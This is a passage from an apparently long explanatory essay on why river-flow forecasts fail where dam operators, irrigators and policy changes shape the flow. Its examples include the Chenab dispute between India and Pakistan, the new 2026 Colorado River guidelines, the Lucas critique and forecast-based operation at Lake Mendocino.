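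The timing favours rain as the main cause, since Pakistan's forecasters predicted the high flood from the weather days before the accusations. A release could still have made the peak higher or earlier. The timing also doesn't resolve the complaint about notice, which matters to people downstream whatever caused the flood. The severity was unclear too, because the July 22 advisory used the term "high flood" while the provincial disaster agency classed the 128,000 cfs at Marala as low-level flooding.

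People in Pakistan also make decisions that change the Chenab's flow. During the worse floods of August 2025, Pakistani authorities blew up part of the riverbank to keep water away from the city of Jhang. A model forecasting the flow there from weather and upstream gauges would have had no data showing that this was about to happen.

### River data since April 2025

India and Pakistan used to exchange river data through the Permanent Indus Commission, a joint body under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that updates were nearly continuous between July and October, but that the arrangement had been weakening for a decade. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India put the treaty "in abeyance". India accused Pakistan of backing the attackers, which Pakistan denies.

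India then stopped the exchange between the two countries' water officials, according to a Reuters report published in The Star as *Pakistan says floods made worse by Indian action* (2025). Instead, it sent flood warnings through its embassy in Islamabad, including four in less than a week that August. Pakistan's planning minister told Reuters the data came too slowly and with too little detail, but an Indian government source said "all the information is being passed on".

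The Week's *Pakistani officials mock India's goodwill gesture on impending flood* (2025) relays a more specific complaint. Alerts for two other rivers, the Tawi and the Sutlej, reportedly gave little more than the words "high flood", while earlier alerts had included expected volumes and times. Both governments agree that some exchange continued. India's foreign ministry said it was sharing data through diplomatic channels, outside the treaty, according to The Tribune's *Flood data being shared with Pakistan on humanitarian grounds*. Pakistan's foreign ministry acknowledged the information but called it less detailed than in the past, according to Arab News' *Pakistan says India not providing detailed river data*. Ease My Prep's *India rejects Pakistan claim of engineered Chenab flooding; to share flood data* (2026) reports at least 23 exchanges in 2025, but it is a weaker source, an exam-preparation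 site's summary of a newspaper article.

Flood warnings don't cover ordinary dam operation. In December 2025 Pakistan's deputy prime minister complained of "abrupt variations" in the Chenab between December 7 and 15, outside the monsoon, and accused India of withholding hydrological data. India had not yet commented when Shelton (2025) reported this in *Pakistan says India 'weaponizing water' at border*. In August 2026 the Pakistani channel Dunya News blamed the Salal and Baglihar dams for a one-day fall of 53,000 cfs at Marala (*Indian water aggression as Chenab River flow drops by 53,000 cusecs*, 2026). Flow also drops when rain stops, so that case raises the same question as the July flood.

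The decisions at Baglihar were recorded in logbooks. The Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 19* (2026) concerns the logbooks for the operating pools there and at Kishanganga, another Indian plant. India had disclosed logbook data only in separate, confidential proceedings before a neutral expert. The court in The Hague told India to produce the logbooks by February 9, 2026, or explain a refusal, according to Geo News' *IWT dispute*. India doesn't recognise the court and refused to take part, according to News Arena India's *Indus water talks stall as India rejects Hague arbitration* (2026). Aaj News' *Indus Waters Treaty* cites unnamed sources who said India let the deadline pass.

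On August 31 the court ruled that the treaty "remains fully in force" (Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*) and that India must honour it, but India rejected the ruling (AP's *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (2026)). In July India had promised only to keep sharing high-flood data, but a forecaster would also need routine figures for inflow, pool levels and releases.

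### Generic release rules

Where no records exist, modellers can assume a rule for how much water a reservoir releases. Hanasaki, Kanae and Oki (2006) proposed a widely used one in *A reservoir operation scheme for global river routing models*. Their rule requires the reservoir's capacity and main purpose, an estimate of its inflow and, for irrigation dams, an estimate of downstream demand.

The rule starts each operating year in the month when inflow usually drops below its annual average. It sets the release in month $m$ as

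$$R_m = w\,k\,r_m + (1-w)\,I_m, \qquad k = \frac{S_0}{0.85\,C}$$

Here $r_m$ is a target release, $I_m$ the month's inflow, $S_0$ the storage at the start of the operating year and $C$ the capacity. The factor $k$ cuts releases for the whole year if the reservoir starts low. The weight $w$ depends on $c$, the capacity divided by the average annual inflow. It is $(c/0.5)^2$ for reservoirs with $c$ below 0.5 and 1 for larger ones, so a small reservoir passes on much of its inflow and a large one mostly follows its target. The target follows farmers' seasonal demand for irrigation dams and is the average inflow for all others.

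For example, a reservoir might supply no irrigation, hold up to 40% of a year's inflow, receive 30 m³/s on average and start the year 68% full. Then $w$ is 0.64 and $k$ is 0.8. In a wet month, when inflow is 60 m³/s, the rule gives a release of 0.64 × 0.8 × 30 + 0.36 × 60, or about 37 m³/s.

This procedure doesn't detect what a particular operator did. It assigns the same release to any two dams with the same size, purpose and inflow, and it gives a hydropower dam the same steady target as a boating lake. Because the rule is monthly, it also can't show which day an operator released water. These limits help explain why the generic-rule models in Ouyang and colleagues' review seldom scored above 0.65. A rough rule can still be better than ignoring the dam, because it shifts some of the modelled flow from wet months to dry ones.

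### Rules fitted to operating records

A modeller can use past records of storage and release to estimate the rule a reservoir operator has been following. Yassin, Razavi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Representation and improved parameterization of reservoir operation in hydrological and land-surface models*. They divided each reservoir into zones by how full it was, with boundaries and target releases that change from month to month. Within each zone, the model uses a straight-line relation to calculate release based on storage and inflow. The fitting procedure adjusts the boundaries and targets until the simulated storage and release match the records as closely as possible.

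The method was developed and tested on 37 reservoirs in several parts of the world, and it was more accurate than other widely used approaches. A simpler version, which sets the zones from statistics of past operation instead of a full search, also beat those approaches. Much of what operators do is therefore regular enough to infer from a modest amount of data.

Turner, Steyaert and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to a whole country in *Water storage and release policies for all large reservoirs of conterminous United States*. They estimated a normal range of storage for each week of the year. In their rules, releases follow a seasonal cycle, adjusted for where storage falls within that range and for the current inflow. They fitted these rules at 595 reservoirs with suitable records and used the rules of similar dams for about 1,300 others. The rules for the second group are again partly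 guesses, though better informed than a single formula for the world.

A fitted rule gives the usual response to a given storage and inflow. If an operator has released both 60 and 140 m³/s in the same conditions, the fitted release will be near 100, as in the earlier example. The scatter around the rule is a rough upper estimate of the operator's discretion, because some of the scatter will come from errors in the records or from the fitted rule having the wrong shape.

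Zhao and Cai (2020) tried to represent some of that scatter in *Deriving representative reservoir operation rules using a hidden Markov-decision tree model*. They assumed that an operator switches between a few sets of rules, and estimated both the rules and the pattern of switching from the records. Their method can separate a drought routine from a normal one, for example, where a single fitted curve would combine them, but it can't explain a release the operator has made only once.

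In simulations over several months, errors in the releases also accumulate in the lake's volume. If the rule releases 5 m³/s too little for 30 days, the simulated lake will hold about 13 million cubic metres too much water. The rule then tends to release more because the simulated lake is fuller, so the total release over a season may be about right even when the weekly releases are wrong.

### Reservoir storage from space

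Satellites can measure reservoirs whose owners publish no data. Cameras measure a reservoir's area on clear days, and radar can measure it through cloud. Radar or laser altimeters measure the height of the surface. Multiplying the area by the change in height gives an approximate change in storage, and a map of the valley's shape makes the estimate more accurate.

Cooley, Ryan and Smith (2021), in *Human alteration of global surface water storage variability*, used NASA's ICESat-2 laser altimeter to measure 227,386 lakes and reservoirs over 22 months. Seasonal water levels varied by an average of 0.86 metres in reservoirs and 0.22 metres in natural water bodies. Reservoirs accounted for 57% of the seasonal variation in the world's surface water storage. Satellites can therefore clearly detect the combined effect of human management, but inferring a single operator's release is much harder.

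The water balance gives an estimate of the release, which is the inflow minus evaporation, withdrawals and the change in storage. The change in storage can be measured quite accurately. The SWOT satellite, which NASA and the French space agency launched in December 2022, was designed to measure the height of water bodies larger than one square kilometre to an accuracy of 10 centimetres. For a lake of 10 square kilometres, a 10-centimetre error in height is a 1 million cubic metre error in volume. If two passes ten days apart have independent errors of this size, the estimate of the average release over those days will be off by about 1.6 m³/s.

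The inflow estimate is usually the larger source of error. If the true inflow is 100 m³/s and a weather-driven model's estimate is 20% too high, the inferred release will be 20 m³/s too high, even if the altimeter measures the lake perfectly. A gauge upstream could correct this.

The other limit is how often the satellite passes. SWOT's orbit repeats every 21 days, and even places it passes more than once per cycle go days between measurements. An operator could release a large pulse of water and refill the lake between passes, leaving no change to measure. The July 2026 rise on the Chenab took about four days, under monsoon cloud that blocks ordinary cameras. Satellite data are therefore better suited to fitting a seasonal release rule, or correcting a model's estimate of how full a lake is, than to warning people about an imminent release.

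### Irrigation from space

Researchers can use satellite data to estimate how much irrigation water crops consumed, though satellites can't measure pumping directly. They first use surface temperature, vegetation and reflected light to estimate evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from soil and plants. They then subtract what rain could have supplied.

OpenET, an American system, combines several such estimates. Volk, Huntington and colleagues (2024) compared its results with ground measurements in *Assessing the accuracy of OpenET satellite-based evapotranspiration data to support water resource and land management applications*. For cropland, the average error was 15.8 millimetres a month, about 17% of the measured amount.

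That error is proportionally larger for irrigation. Suppose a field loses 100 millimetres of water in a month, and rain supplied 30 of them. Irrigation supplied the other 70, so an error of 17 millimetres is about a quarter of the irrigation. The amount that farmers took from the river is even less certain, because some of the water they pump never reaches the crop. If between 60% and 90% reaches it, they pumped the equivalent of 78 to 117 millimetres. Some of the water that doesn't reach the crop may drain back to the river weeks later.

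Satellite images also don't show where the water came from. Two fields can look identical when one farmer pumps from the river and the other from a deep well or a pond. Frost protection would be especially hard to detect, since growers run sprinklers for only a few hours on cold nights, when little water evaporates. A monthly irrigation estimate could improve a forecast of August flows on the Russian River without helping to forecast flows on the April nights when the trout were stranded.

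### Recent gauge readings

Adding the latest measured flow to the model's inputs is simpler than any of these methods. The gauge reading reflects upstream releases and withdrawals, whether or not anyone recorded the reason for them. The network can then learn how long the effects of a decision usually last without having to identify the decision.

In *Enhancing Streamflow Forecast and Extracting Insights*, Feng, Fang and Shen (2020) added recent flow to an LSTM's inputs. Its daily forecasts across the United States had a median NSE of 0.86. Even the previous month's average flow helped. The gains were largest where flow changes little from day to day, and forecasts stayed poor in dry basins with floods that last a single day. The study used CAMELS basins, which were selected for minimal human disturbance, so the result mostly concerns natural storage such as groundwater. The amount of water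 in a large reservoir also changes slowly, but its operator can change the release in minutes.

The earlier example shows how the benefit fades. Suppose the operator who releases 60 or 140 m³/s keeps yesterday's choice 90% of the time, and the weather explains everything else. The chance that the release $k$ days ahead matches today's is $(1 + 0.8^k)/2$, which gives these limits:

| Days ahead | Chance of the same release | Highest possible NSE |
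|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.53 |
| 7 | 60% | 0.39 |

After a week the reading adds almost nothing, and the limit is close to the 0.36 that applies without it. A high average score would also not show when the errors occur. The one-day forecast is nearly right when the operator changes nothing but very wrong on the days the operator switches, which is when people downstream most need a warning.

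Gauges further upstream give some of that warning. On July 22, when the Chenab was already high at Marala, Pakistan's forecasters expected high floods downstream at Khanki and Qadirabad within 10 to 18 hours. They could predict this without knowing whether rain or an opened gate had raised the river. The gauges useful for forecasting floods at Marala itself are in India.

### Do operators' rules make them predictable?

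One could object that this guesswork is unnecessary because operators are constrained by guide curves, legal minimum flows and contracts, which a good model should learn just as it learns how snow melts.

A model can largely work out unrecorded release decisions when the forecaster knows the reservoir's storage, inflow and purpose. Neural networks given measurements of storage and inflow at single reservoirs have scored about 0.85 or more, and the rules fitted by Yassin and colleagues also support this conclusion. If a release follows exactly from storage, inflow and the date, anyone with those three values and enough past examples can predict it, and the decision adds nothing to the error floor.

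But a person can follow a rule perfectly and still be unpredictable to someone who doesn't know the rule's inputs. A hydropower operator might always release 140 m³/s when the price of electricity is above a set level and 60 when it is below. A forecaster who knows the price makes no error. If the price is above that level half the time and is unrelated to the local weather, a forecaster who doesn't know it has the same error variance as in the coin-toss case, 1,600. Prices do depend partly on weather, so the lowest error variance that forecaster could achieve would be somewhere between 0 and 1,600.

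Competing demands for water also affect how much a reservoir releases. *Fill-and-Spill* (2024), a study of computer-controlled reservoir operation, describes how Folsom Reservoir in northern California operates together with other reservoirs to meet urban, farm and environmental demands across the state. A release from Folsom can therefore depend on how full another reservoir is, or on a demand far outside the American River basin. A complete record of Folsom's own storage and inflow wouldn't include either.

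A legal minimum flow limits how little an operator can release, but the operator still has discretion over how much more to release, and when. Bonnema and Hossain (2017), in *Inferring reservoir operating patterns across the Mekong Basin using only space observations*, found that reservoirs altered streamflow by anywhere from 11% to 130% of its natural variability. Size, use and location didn't explain the differences, and they took this as a sign of how much human decisions vary. Errors in the satellite estimates could account for part of the spread, but the result is still a reason not to infer an operator's behaviour from a dam's attributes.

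Even a dam's stated purpose may not show how its operators use the water. In the arbitration over the Indus rivers, Pakistan argues that the logbooks from Baglihar and Kishanganga show that only a fraction of the water in the operating pools has been used to generate power. The court had not ruled on that claim when it asked for the logbooks. If Pakistan is right, a model that assumed these pools rise and fall with electricity demand would predict releases that the operators never made.

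## What happens when the decision makers change their rules?

A model that has learned an operator's release rule from old records will keep predicting releases under that rule after the operator adopts a different one. The weather and the physics may not have changed, so the model's inputs don't reflect the new rule.

### A new contract at an old reservoir

Suppose a reservoir receives 40 m³/s in the driest quarter of the year, 120 in the wettest and 80 in the other two. For thirty years the operator has released 40 m³/s plus half the inflow, and a network trained on those years has learned this rule exactly. The operator then signs a contract to supply farms in the dry quarter, and from then on releases 120 m³/s minus half the inflow. The weather repeats itself:

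| Quarter | Inflow | Predicted release | Actual release | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Middle | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Wet | 120 | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Middle | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 3,200 and the squared departures from the average to 800, so the NSE falls from 1 to −3. The correlation also falls, from 1 to −1. The predictions still have the right average and spread, so someone who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

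More generally, let $m_0(X)$ be the average outcome for given inputs under the old rule and $m_1(X)$ the average under the new one. A model that has learned $m_0$ perfectly will then have the error

$$E[(Y - m_0(X))^2] = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)] + E[(m_1(X) - m_0(X))^2]$$

The first term on the right is the error floor from the previous section, computed under the new rule. The second is the error added by the rule change, and more data from before the change can't reduce it. If a share $w$ of the training years comes from after the change and the network can't distinguish the two periods, it learns a mixture of the rules, which multiplies the second term by $(1-w)^2$. In the example, adding two new years to the thirty old ones raises the NSE only from −3 to about −2.5. With equal numbers of old and new years, it would reach 0.

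Adding recent gauge readings would reduce the error in a forecast for tomorrow, but much less in one for next season.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had a version of this problem in the 1970s. Governments used large statistical models to estimate what a tax cut or a change in interest rates would do. The modellers changed the policy in the equations and kept everything else as past data had suggested. Robert Lucas objected to this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and his argument runs as follows:

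1. The equations in such a model, for example the one linking household spending to income, summarise people's decision rules.
2. People choose those rules partly on the basis of what they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government behaves.
3. A change in policy therefore gives people reason to change their decision rules.
4. So an equation estimated under the old policy need not hold under the new one.

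The modellers assumed that the next state of the economy was $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, z_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$, where $z_t$ is the policy setting, $\varepsilon_t$ is random and $\theta$ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from data. Lucas replied that $\theta$ depends on $\lambda$, the rule by which the government chooses $z_t$, so predicting the effect of a new rule with the old $\theta$ gives the wrong answer.

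Household spending was one of Lucas's examples. People tend to spend most of a rise in income that they expect to last, and save more of a windfall. Suppose nearly all past income changes were lasting, and households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. A model fitted to those years would predict that a one-off rebate of $1,000 raises spending by $900. If households treat the rebate as a windfall and spend $300, the prediction is three times the actual increase, even though the model described the past correctly.

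Lucas accepted that these models could forecast well over short periods. He denied that this was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy, since short-term accuracy only requires that people keep behaving as they did before.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. If people don't hear of a new policy, don't believe it will last, or decide by habit, their behaviour stays the same and the old equation still holds. Lucas thought any change in policy would systematically alter the models. The premises alone show only that it can, and measuring how much it does requires data.

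In the reservoir example, the forecast failed when the operator's rule changed, even though nobody else responded. The Lucas critique also applies, because farmers who can now count on water in the dry quarter may plant different crops and so change how much they pump.

### How large were the shifts in economic data?

Economists who looked for these shifts often failed to find them. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed the published tests and found almost no evidence that the critique mattered for the equations tested.

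By 2005, estimates of how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates suggested that its behaviour had changed over the previous few decades. Yet models that predict variables such as inflation and output from their own past values often passed stability tests over the same period. Glenn Rudebusch offered an explanation in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005). He examined model economies in which people look ahead and respond to policy. When the policy rule changed by about as much as the Fed's had, the coefficients of the simple forecasting models moved little. The Lucas critique could therefore be correct in principle, with effects too small for the usual tests to detect.

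A test can easily miss a modest but real change. Suppose a coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after a policy change, and the estimate for each period has a standard error of 0.08. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the fall only about one time in seven.

Critics of this reply blame the tests. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) had already simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important and found that a popular test could not detect it in samples of realistic length. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2010) pointed out that the Fed's change of policy altered the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients. Stability tests that ignore the change in error size have little power. When Lubik and Surico allowed for it, they found that the critique mattered in both real US data and simulated data.

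Both sides agree that the result depends on the size of the policy change. The term $E[(m_1 - m_0)^2]$ is large when the new rule calls for very different actions in conditions that occur often. The result also depends on how much the decision makers control. The Fed influences spending indirectly, through millions of people who have many other things to consider, while a dam operator sets the flow below the dam. The small shifts in macroeconomic data are therefore a poor guide to how a new release rule would affect a heavily regulated river.

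### The Colorado River's new rules

The Colorado is about as regulated as a large river can be. In 1999 its reservoirs held 55.8 million acre-feet (maf), about 94% of their capacity, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2008). One maf is about 1.2 billion cubic metres. So their capacity was about 59 maf, nearly six times the river's recent annual natural flow. The two largest reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. Arizona, California and Nevada, the Lower Basin states, take their water from Lake Mead and the river below it.

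The Interior Department adopted guidelines in December 2007 for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead through 2026. It signed their replacement on August 21, 2026, after the seven states that share the Colorado River had failed to agree on one. The department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) sets outer limits for 2027 to 2036. Its *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) contains the detailed rules, but only for 2027 and 2028. Releases from Lake Powell follow a water year that starts on October 1, so the new rules already apply there. Deliveries from Lake Mead follow the calendar year and change in January.

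The rules may not last two years. Nevada and its water agencies sued over them in August, and an environmental group filed a second suit on December 2, asking a judge to throw out the decision (Newsday, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules over dangers to threatened Grand Canyon fish*). Arizona has joined Nevada's suit. The agency that supplies Arizona's largest cities has asked to join too, but in late October it was still working on an agreement with California and Nevada for the years through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). Without an agreement, the Interior Department plans to impose the same total cut. Mexico accepted less water in a separate deal in September (Hager, 2026, *U.S. and Mexico sign new Colorado River sharing deal*).

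The table compares the written rules, with volumes in maf per year.

| Condition | 2007 guidelines | 2027–2028 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Powell at 3,600 feet | Release 8.23, or 7.0 to 9.0 if Mead is below 1,075 feet | Start at 8.23, 8.0 or 7.5 |
| Powell at 3,550 feet | Release 7.48, or 8.23 if Mead is below 1,025 feet | Start at 8.0, 7.5 or 7.0 |
| Powell at 3,520 feet | Release 7.0 to 9.5, to balance the two lakes | Release 7.0, or 6.0 to 7.0 if the lake would otherwise fall below 3,510 feet |
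| Water for the Lower Basin states | 7.5, falling in steps to 7.0 as Mead drops | 6.25 |

Under the new rules, Reclamation, the agency that runs the dams, picks the largest listed release that should keep Lake Powell above 3,510 feet. It can later cut the release to 6.0 million acre-feet, or to 5.0 million in an emergency, and can raise it after a wet winter.

Lake Powell stood at 3,519 feet on October 12, according to Thompson (2026) in *Colorado River Experts*. At that level, the old rule required a release of at least 7.0 million acre-feet, while the new rule allows at most that much in an ordinary year. A network that had learned the old rule perfectly would almost certainly predict too much water in the Grand Canyon.

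Lake Mead's level also stops affecting releases from Lake Powell. The old rule often sent more water down when Lake Mead was low, but the new one depends on Lake Powell alone. The 2007 *Interim Guidelines for the Operation of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* also reduced deliveries to the Lower Basin in steps as Lake Mead fell, for example to 7.167 maf when the lake was between 1,075 and 1,050 feet. In 2027 and 2028, deliveries are 6.25 maf at almost any level, although a very low or high lake leads to consultation. A later drought plan had already added cuts to the 2007 scheme, so even the existing record that a model would train on reflects more than one set of rules.

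The new rules also give water agencies reason to behave differently, as Lucas would expect. Agencies can leave conserved water in Lake Mead and withdraw it later. In 2027 and 2028, they cannot withdraw any in a year that starts with the lake below 1,000 feet, and total withdrawals from 2026 through 2028 may not exceed 0.8 maf. An agency that doubts it will get its water back may save less or withdraw its water early. Past data on how much agencies save in dry years would then be misleading.

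### Changes in practice before the rules changed

Operators began departing from the 2007 guidelines well before they expired. In spring 2026, after the lowest snowpack on record, the Interior Department cut that year's release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6.0 million. It also decided to send up to 1 million acre-feet of extra water from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream on the Green River. A weather-driven model for the Green River below that dam would have predicted very low flow in such a dry year, but the operators were adding water because of the drought.

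Some changes in practice don't affect the volume of water released. In 2024 and 2025 Reclamation sent part of the flow through tubes low in Glen Canyon Dam, which cooled the river enough to stop smallmouth bass from spawning and so protected a threatened native fish. Newsday reports that it didn't do so in 2026. A model of river temperature trained on the summers of 2024 and 2025 would have predicted temperatures that were too low for the summer of 2026.

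Even forecasters who simulate the written rules, instead of learning them from data, have to choose which rules to simulate. The Bureau of Reclamation's official projection in June 2026 showed Lake Powell falling by spring 2027 to the lowest level at which the dam can generate power. The agency explained that the projection was still based on the expiring guidelines, according to Basin Now's *Bureau Of Reclamation Releases 'June 24-Month Study'* (2026). The agency's new rules are designed to prevent that outcome by cutting releases before the lake falls that far.

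The Bureau of Reclamation expects to issue new guidelines every two years unless the states agree on longer-lasting ones (*Future Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Ouyang and colleagues trained their network on ten years of records, but a network for the Grand Canyon might get only two years of records under each set of rules. It would make more sense to program the published rule into the model and let the network learn the snowmelt, which doesn't depend on the guidelines.

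### Water users who adapt to dams and levees

People also change their behaviour gradually, without any new rule, because the infrastructure around them has changed. Di Baldassarre, Wanders and colleagues (2018) described two such patterns in *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects*. In a supply–demand cycle, a new reservoir makes more water available, cities and farms grow to use it, and the extra demand uses up the original benefit. In the reservoir effect, people come to rely on the stored water and prepare less for drought, so a drought long enough to empty the reservoir does more damage.

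In a supply–demand cycle, the same hot, dry July leaves less water in the river each decade, so a neural network trained on the first ten years after a dam opened would increasingly overestimate the flow below the farms.

The Colorado's early drought years fit the reservoir effect fairly well. Between 1999 and 2007, the river's reservoirs fell from 94% to 54% of capacity during the worst eight-year drought in about a century of records. Lower Basin use stayed at or above its normal 7.5 million acre-feet, and the government had never declared a shortage. A model trained on those years would have learned that drought doesn't reduce deliveries, which was true only while there was stored water to draw on.

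Di Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate these patterns with cases, but we can't tell from these how much of the growth in demand a reservoir causes. Planners build reservoirs where they expect growth, so demand would often have risen anyway. The size of the reservoir's effect matters more to someone deciding whether to build a dam than to a forecaster, whose model goes out of date whatever causes the growth.

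Levees similarly lead people to build closer to rivers. The geographer Gilbert White warned of this in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), and Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013) expressed the idea in equations in *Socio-hydrology: conceptualising human-flood interactions*. In their model, a flood makes a community raise its levees and remember the danger. The higher levees keep out ordinary floods, the memory fades, and people build closer to the river. When a rare flood tops the levees, it does much more damage because more has been built in its path.

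A hypothetical example illustrates how much new building this requires. Without a levee, a town suffers $10 million of damage once every ten years, or $1 million a year on average. A levee that fails only once a century cuts the average to $0.1 million a year if nobody builds anything new. If the property at risk grows twentyfold, each failure costs $200 million and the average rises to $2 million a year, twice what it was before the levee.

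After a town builds a levee, most of the training data from that town would no longer apply to a model that predicts flood damage from river levels. A streamflow model is less affected, but the levee can still raise the flood peak downstream by keeping water in the channel that used to spread over the fields.

### Climate change

A warming climate also makes old records less reliable, with or without dams. *Stationarity Is Dead: Whither Water Management?* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known statement of this. Engineers had long assumed stationarity, meaning that a river's flow varies within fixed limits they can estimate from past records. Milly and colleagues argued that planners should stop relying on this assumption because climate change was altering the averages and extremes of rainfall, evaporation and streamflow too much. They acknowledged that dams and land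 use had already undermined the assumption.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) objected in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards: Stationarity is immortal!* that every prediction has to assume something stays constant, and that giving up on past data too readily makes forecasts worse. This is good advice for rivers like the Colorado, provided the forecaster asks which parts are constant. Snow will keep melting above freezing, but Glen Canyon Dam may not keep releasing 7.48 million acre-feet, because people set that amount and can change it.

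Estimates of natural flow, the flow a river would have without dams and diversions, help separate the effects of climate from those of human decisions. The Colorado's natural flow has averaged 21% less in this century than in the last, and 32% less over the past seven years, according to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026). A new release rule can't cause that decline, because the estimate removes the effect of dams. For a long time, much of the decline did not show up at the gauge below Glen Canyon Dam, because the 2007 rule never called for releasing less than 7.0 million acre-feet a year and Lake Powell shrank to maintain those releases.

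If nobody has estimated a managed river's natural flow, a forecaster can compare the river with nearby reference basins. Climate change should affect them all, while a new release rule affects only the river below the dam, usually from a known date. Slow growth in irrigation is harder to distinguish because it builds up over decades, as warming does. The causes also interact, since falling reservoirs led the government to write the 2007 rules and further drought led to the 2026 ones. A new rule is therefore likely to take effect in the same years as weather that is absent from the model's training data.

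### Why a test on held-out years can miss a rule change

Modellers usually test a network on years they kept out of its training. If the operator followed one rule throughout the record, the network in the reservoir example would score a perfect 1 on any of those years. That score correctly measures how well the network predicts under the old rule, but it doesn't indicate how well the network will predict under the new one.

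A record that includes a few years under the new rule may not help either. With thirty years under the old rule and two under the new one, a modeller who picks six test years at random will miss both new years about two times in three. Testing on the most recent years is safer, but the average can hide a failure after the change. Suppose the rule in the example changes just before the last of ten test years. The network is perfect for nine years and then scores −3, but its overall NSE is 0.60, which a mediocre forecaster could also get. Scoring each year separately would reveal the break.

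Hydrologists can test a model against a change in climate better than against a change in decision makers' rules. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) proposes fitting the model to wet years and testing it on dry ones, or the reverse. Past droughts then serve as a rough substitute for a drier future, but no past year can substitute for a future under rules that nobody has written yet.

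A modeller can still split the record at a known rule change, for instance by training a network on Colorado River data up to 2007 and testing it on later years. The drop in accuracy would give some idea of how much a rule change can affect predictions. Those later years were also unusually dry, so the modeller would need to run the same test on nearby undammed rivers and subtract the accuracy lost there.

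## What happens when people act on the forecast?

Even under a fixed rule, how much water a dam operator releases can depend on a forecast. The operator may release water now to make room for an expected wet month, or hold it back if a dry month is expected. The flow below the dam then depends partly on the forecast, as with the frost releases on the Russian River.

### How many dam operators use forecasts?

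Turner, Xu and Voisin (2020) knew of no national survey of how dam operators use forecasts, so in *Inferred inflow forecast horizons guiding reservoir release decisions across the United States* they looked for signs of forecast use in operating records. They reasoned that if an operator relies on a forecast of the next six weeks' inflow, releases should match the inflow over those six weeks better than they match the water available at the time.

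They had usable records for 316 dams. For each dam and each week of the year, they added the water in the lake to the inflow that actually arrived over the following weeks, trying every period up to 30 weeks. For each period, they fitted a line with one bend relating the release to this total across years. They took the period with the closest fit as their estimate of how far ahead the operator looked, but accepted a longer period only if it explained at least another tenth of the variation in releases.

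The method fits each week separately, so a fixed habit such as releasing water every March doesn't count as foresight. It also gave the right answer for hydropower dams that hold a day's flow or less, whose operators have no use for a long forecast. At Glen Canyon Dam, the estimated period lengthens quickly around New Year, when forecasters issue their first estimates of the spring and summer flow.

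Turner and colleagues counted a dam as using forecasts if its operator seemed to look at least two weeks ahead for three weeks in a row and the fitted line explained more than half the variation in releases. Of the 316 dams, 256 qualified. They then used a classifier trained on features such as elevation and storage to estimate that 1,553 of all 1,927 large US dams, or about 80%, use medium- to long-range inflow forecasts for at least part of the year, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 50.

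The estimate is less certain than its interval implies. In tests, 89% of the dams that the classifier labelled as forecast users met the researchers' definition, but so did about 81% of all the dams tested. The national figure therefore depends heavily on the original sample, which lies west of the Mississippi. Turner and colleagues also describe their dividing line between users and non-users as rather arbitrary.

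A larger uncertainty comes from using later inflow as a substitute for the forecasts, which were not available to the study. This method can miss an operator who trusted a forecast that turned out wrong. It can also indicate foresight where nobody used a weather or streamflow forecast. For example, Agate Reservoir gets nearly all its water by canal from other reservoirs. Its operator normally releases nothing in January, but did release water in 2002 and 2017, before unusually large diversions, probably because the operator knew they were planned. A long release can also cause the later inflow, if it leads an operator upstream to send water to refill the lake.

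The 80% is therefore better read as the share of large dams whose operators seem to anticipate inflow, whatever information they use to do it. Anticipation helped explain releases at the four large western dams where the researchers simulated it, though some of the improvements were only 5% to 10%.

### Lake Mendocino's forecast-based rules

The operating manual for Lake Mendocino now allows operators to use forecasts. Under the old guide curve, the Army Corps of Engineers had to release water to make room for a storm whether or not one was coming. Forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) let operators keep that water while the forecast is dry and release it before a storm arrives.

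The Lake Mendocino water control manual signed in October 2025 lets the US Army Corps of Engineers store up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) of water in space it used to keep empty for floods, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The Corps' draft, *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update*, based the decision to store this water on the National Weather Service's five-day streamflow forecasts. Sonoma Water runs its own daily forecasts of storage and downstream flow in winter and spring, and uses them to recommend releases to the Corps.

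The Corps had tested the approach since October 2018, the start of the 2019 water year. In water year 2020, the third driest in 127 years, the approach increased storage by 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet. Sonoma Water thinks this probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. It reports a 20% increase in storage for 2026, the first year under the new manual, and no increase in flooding during the seven years of trials. The storage gains are measured against an estimate of what the lake would have held under the old rules, and seven years is a short time to test a rule meant for rare floods.

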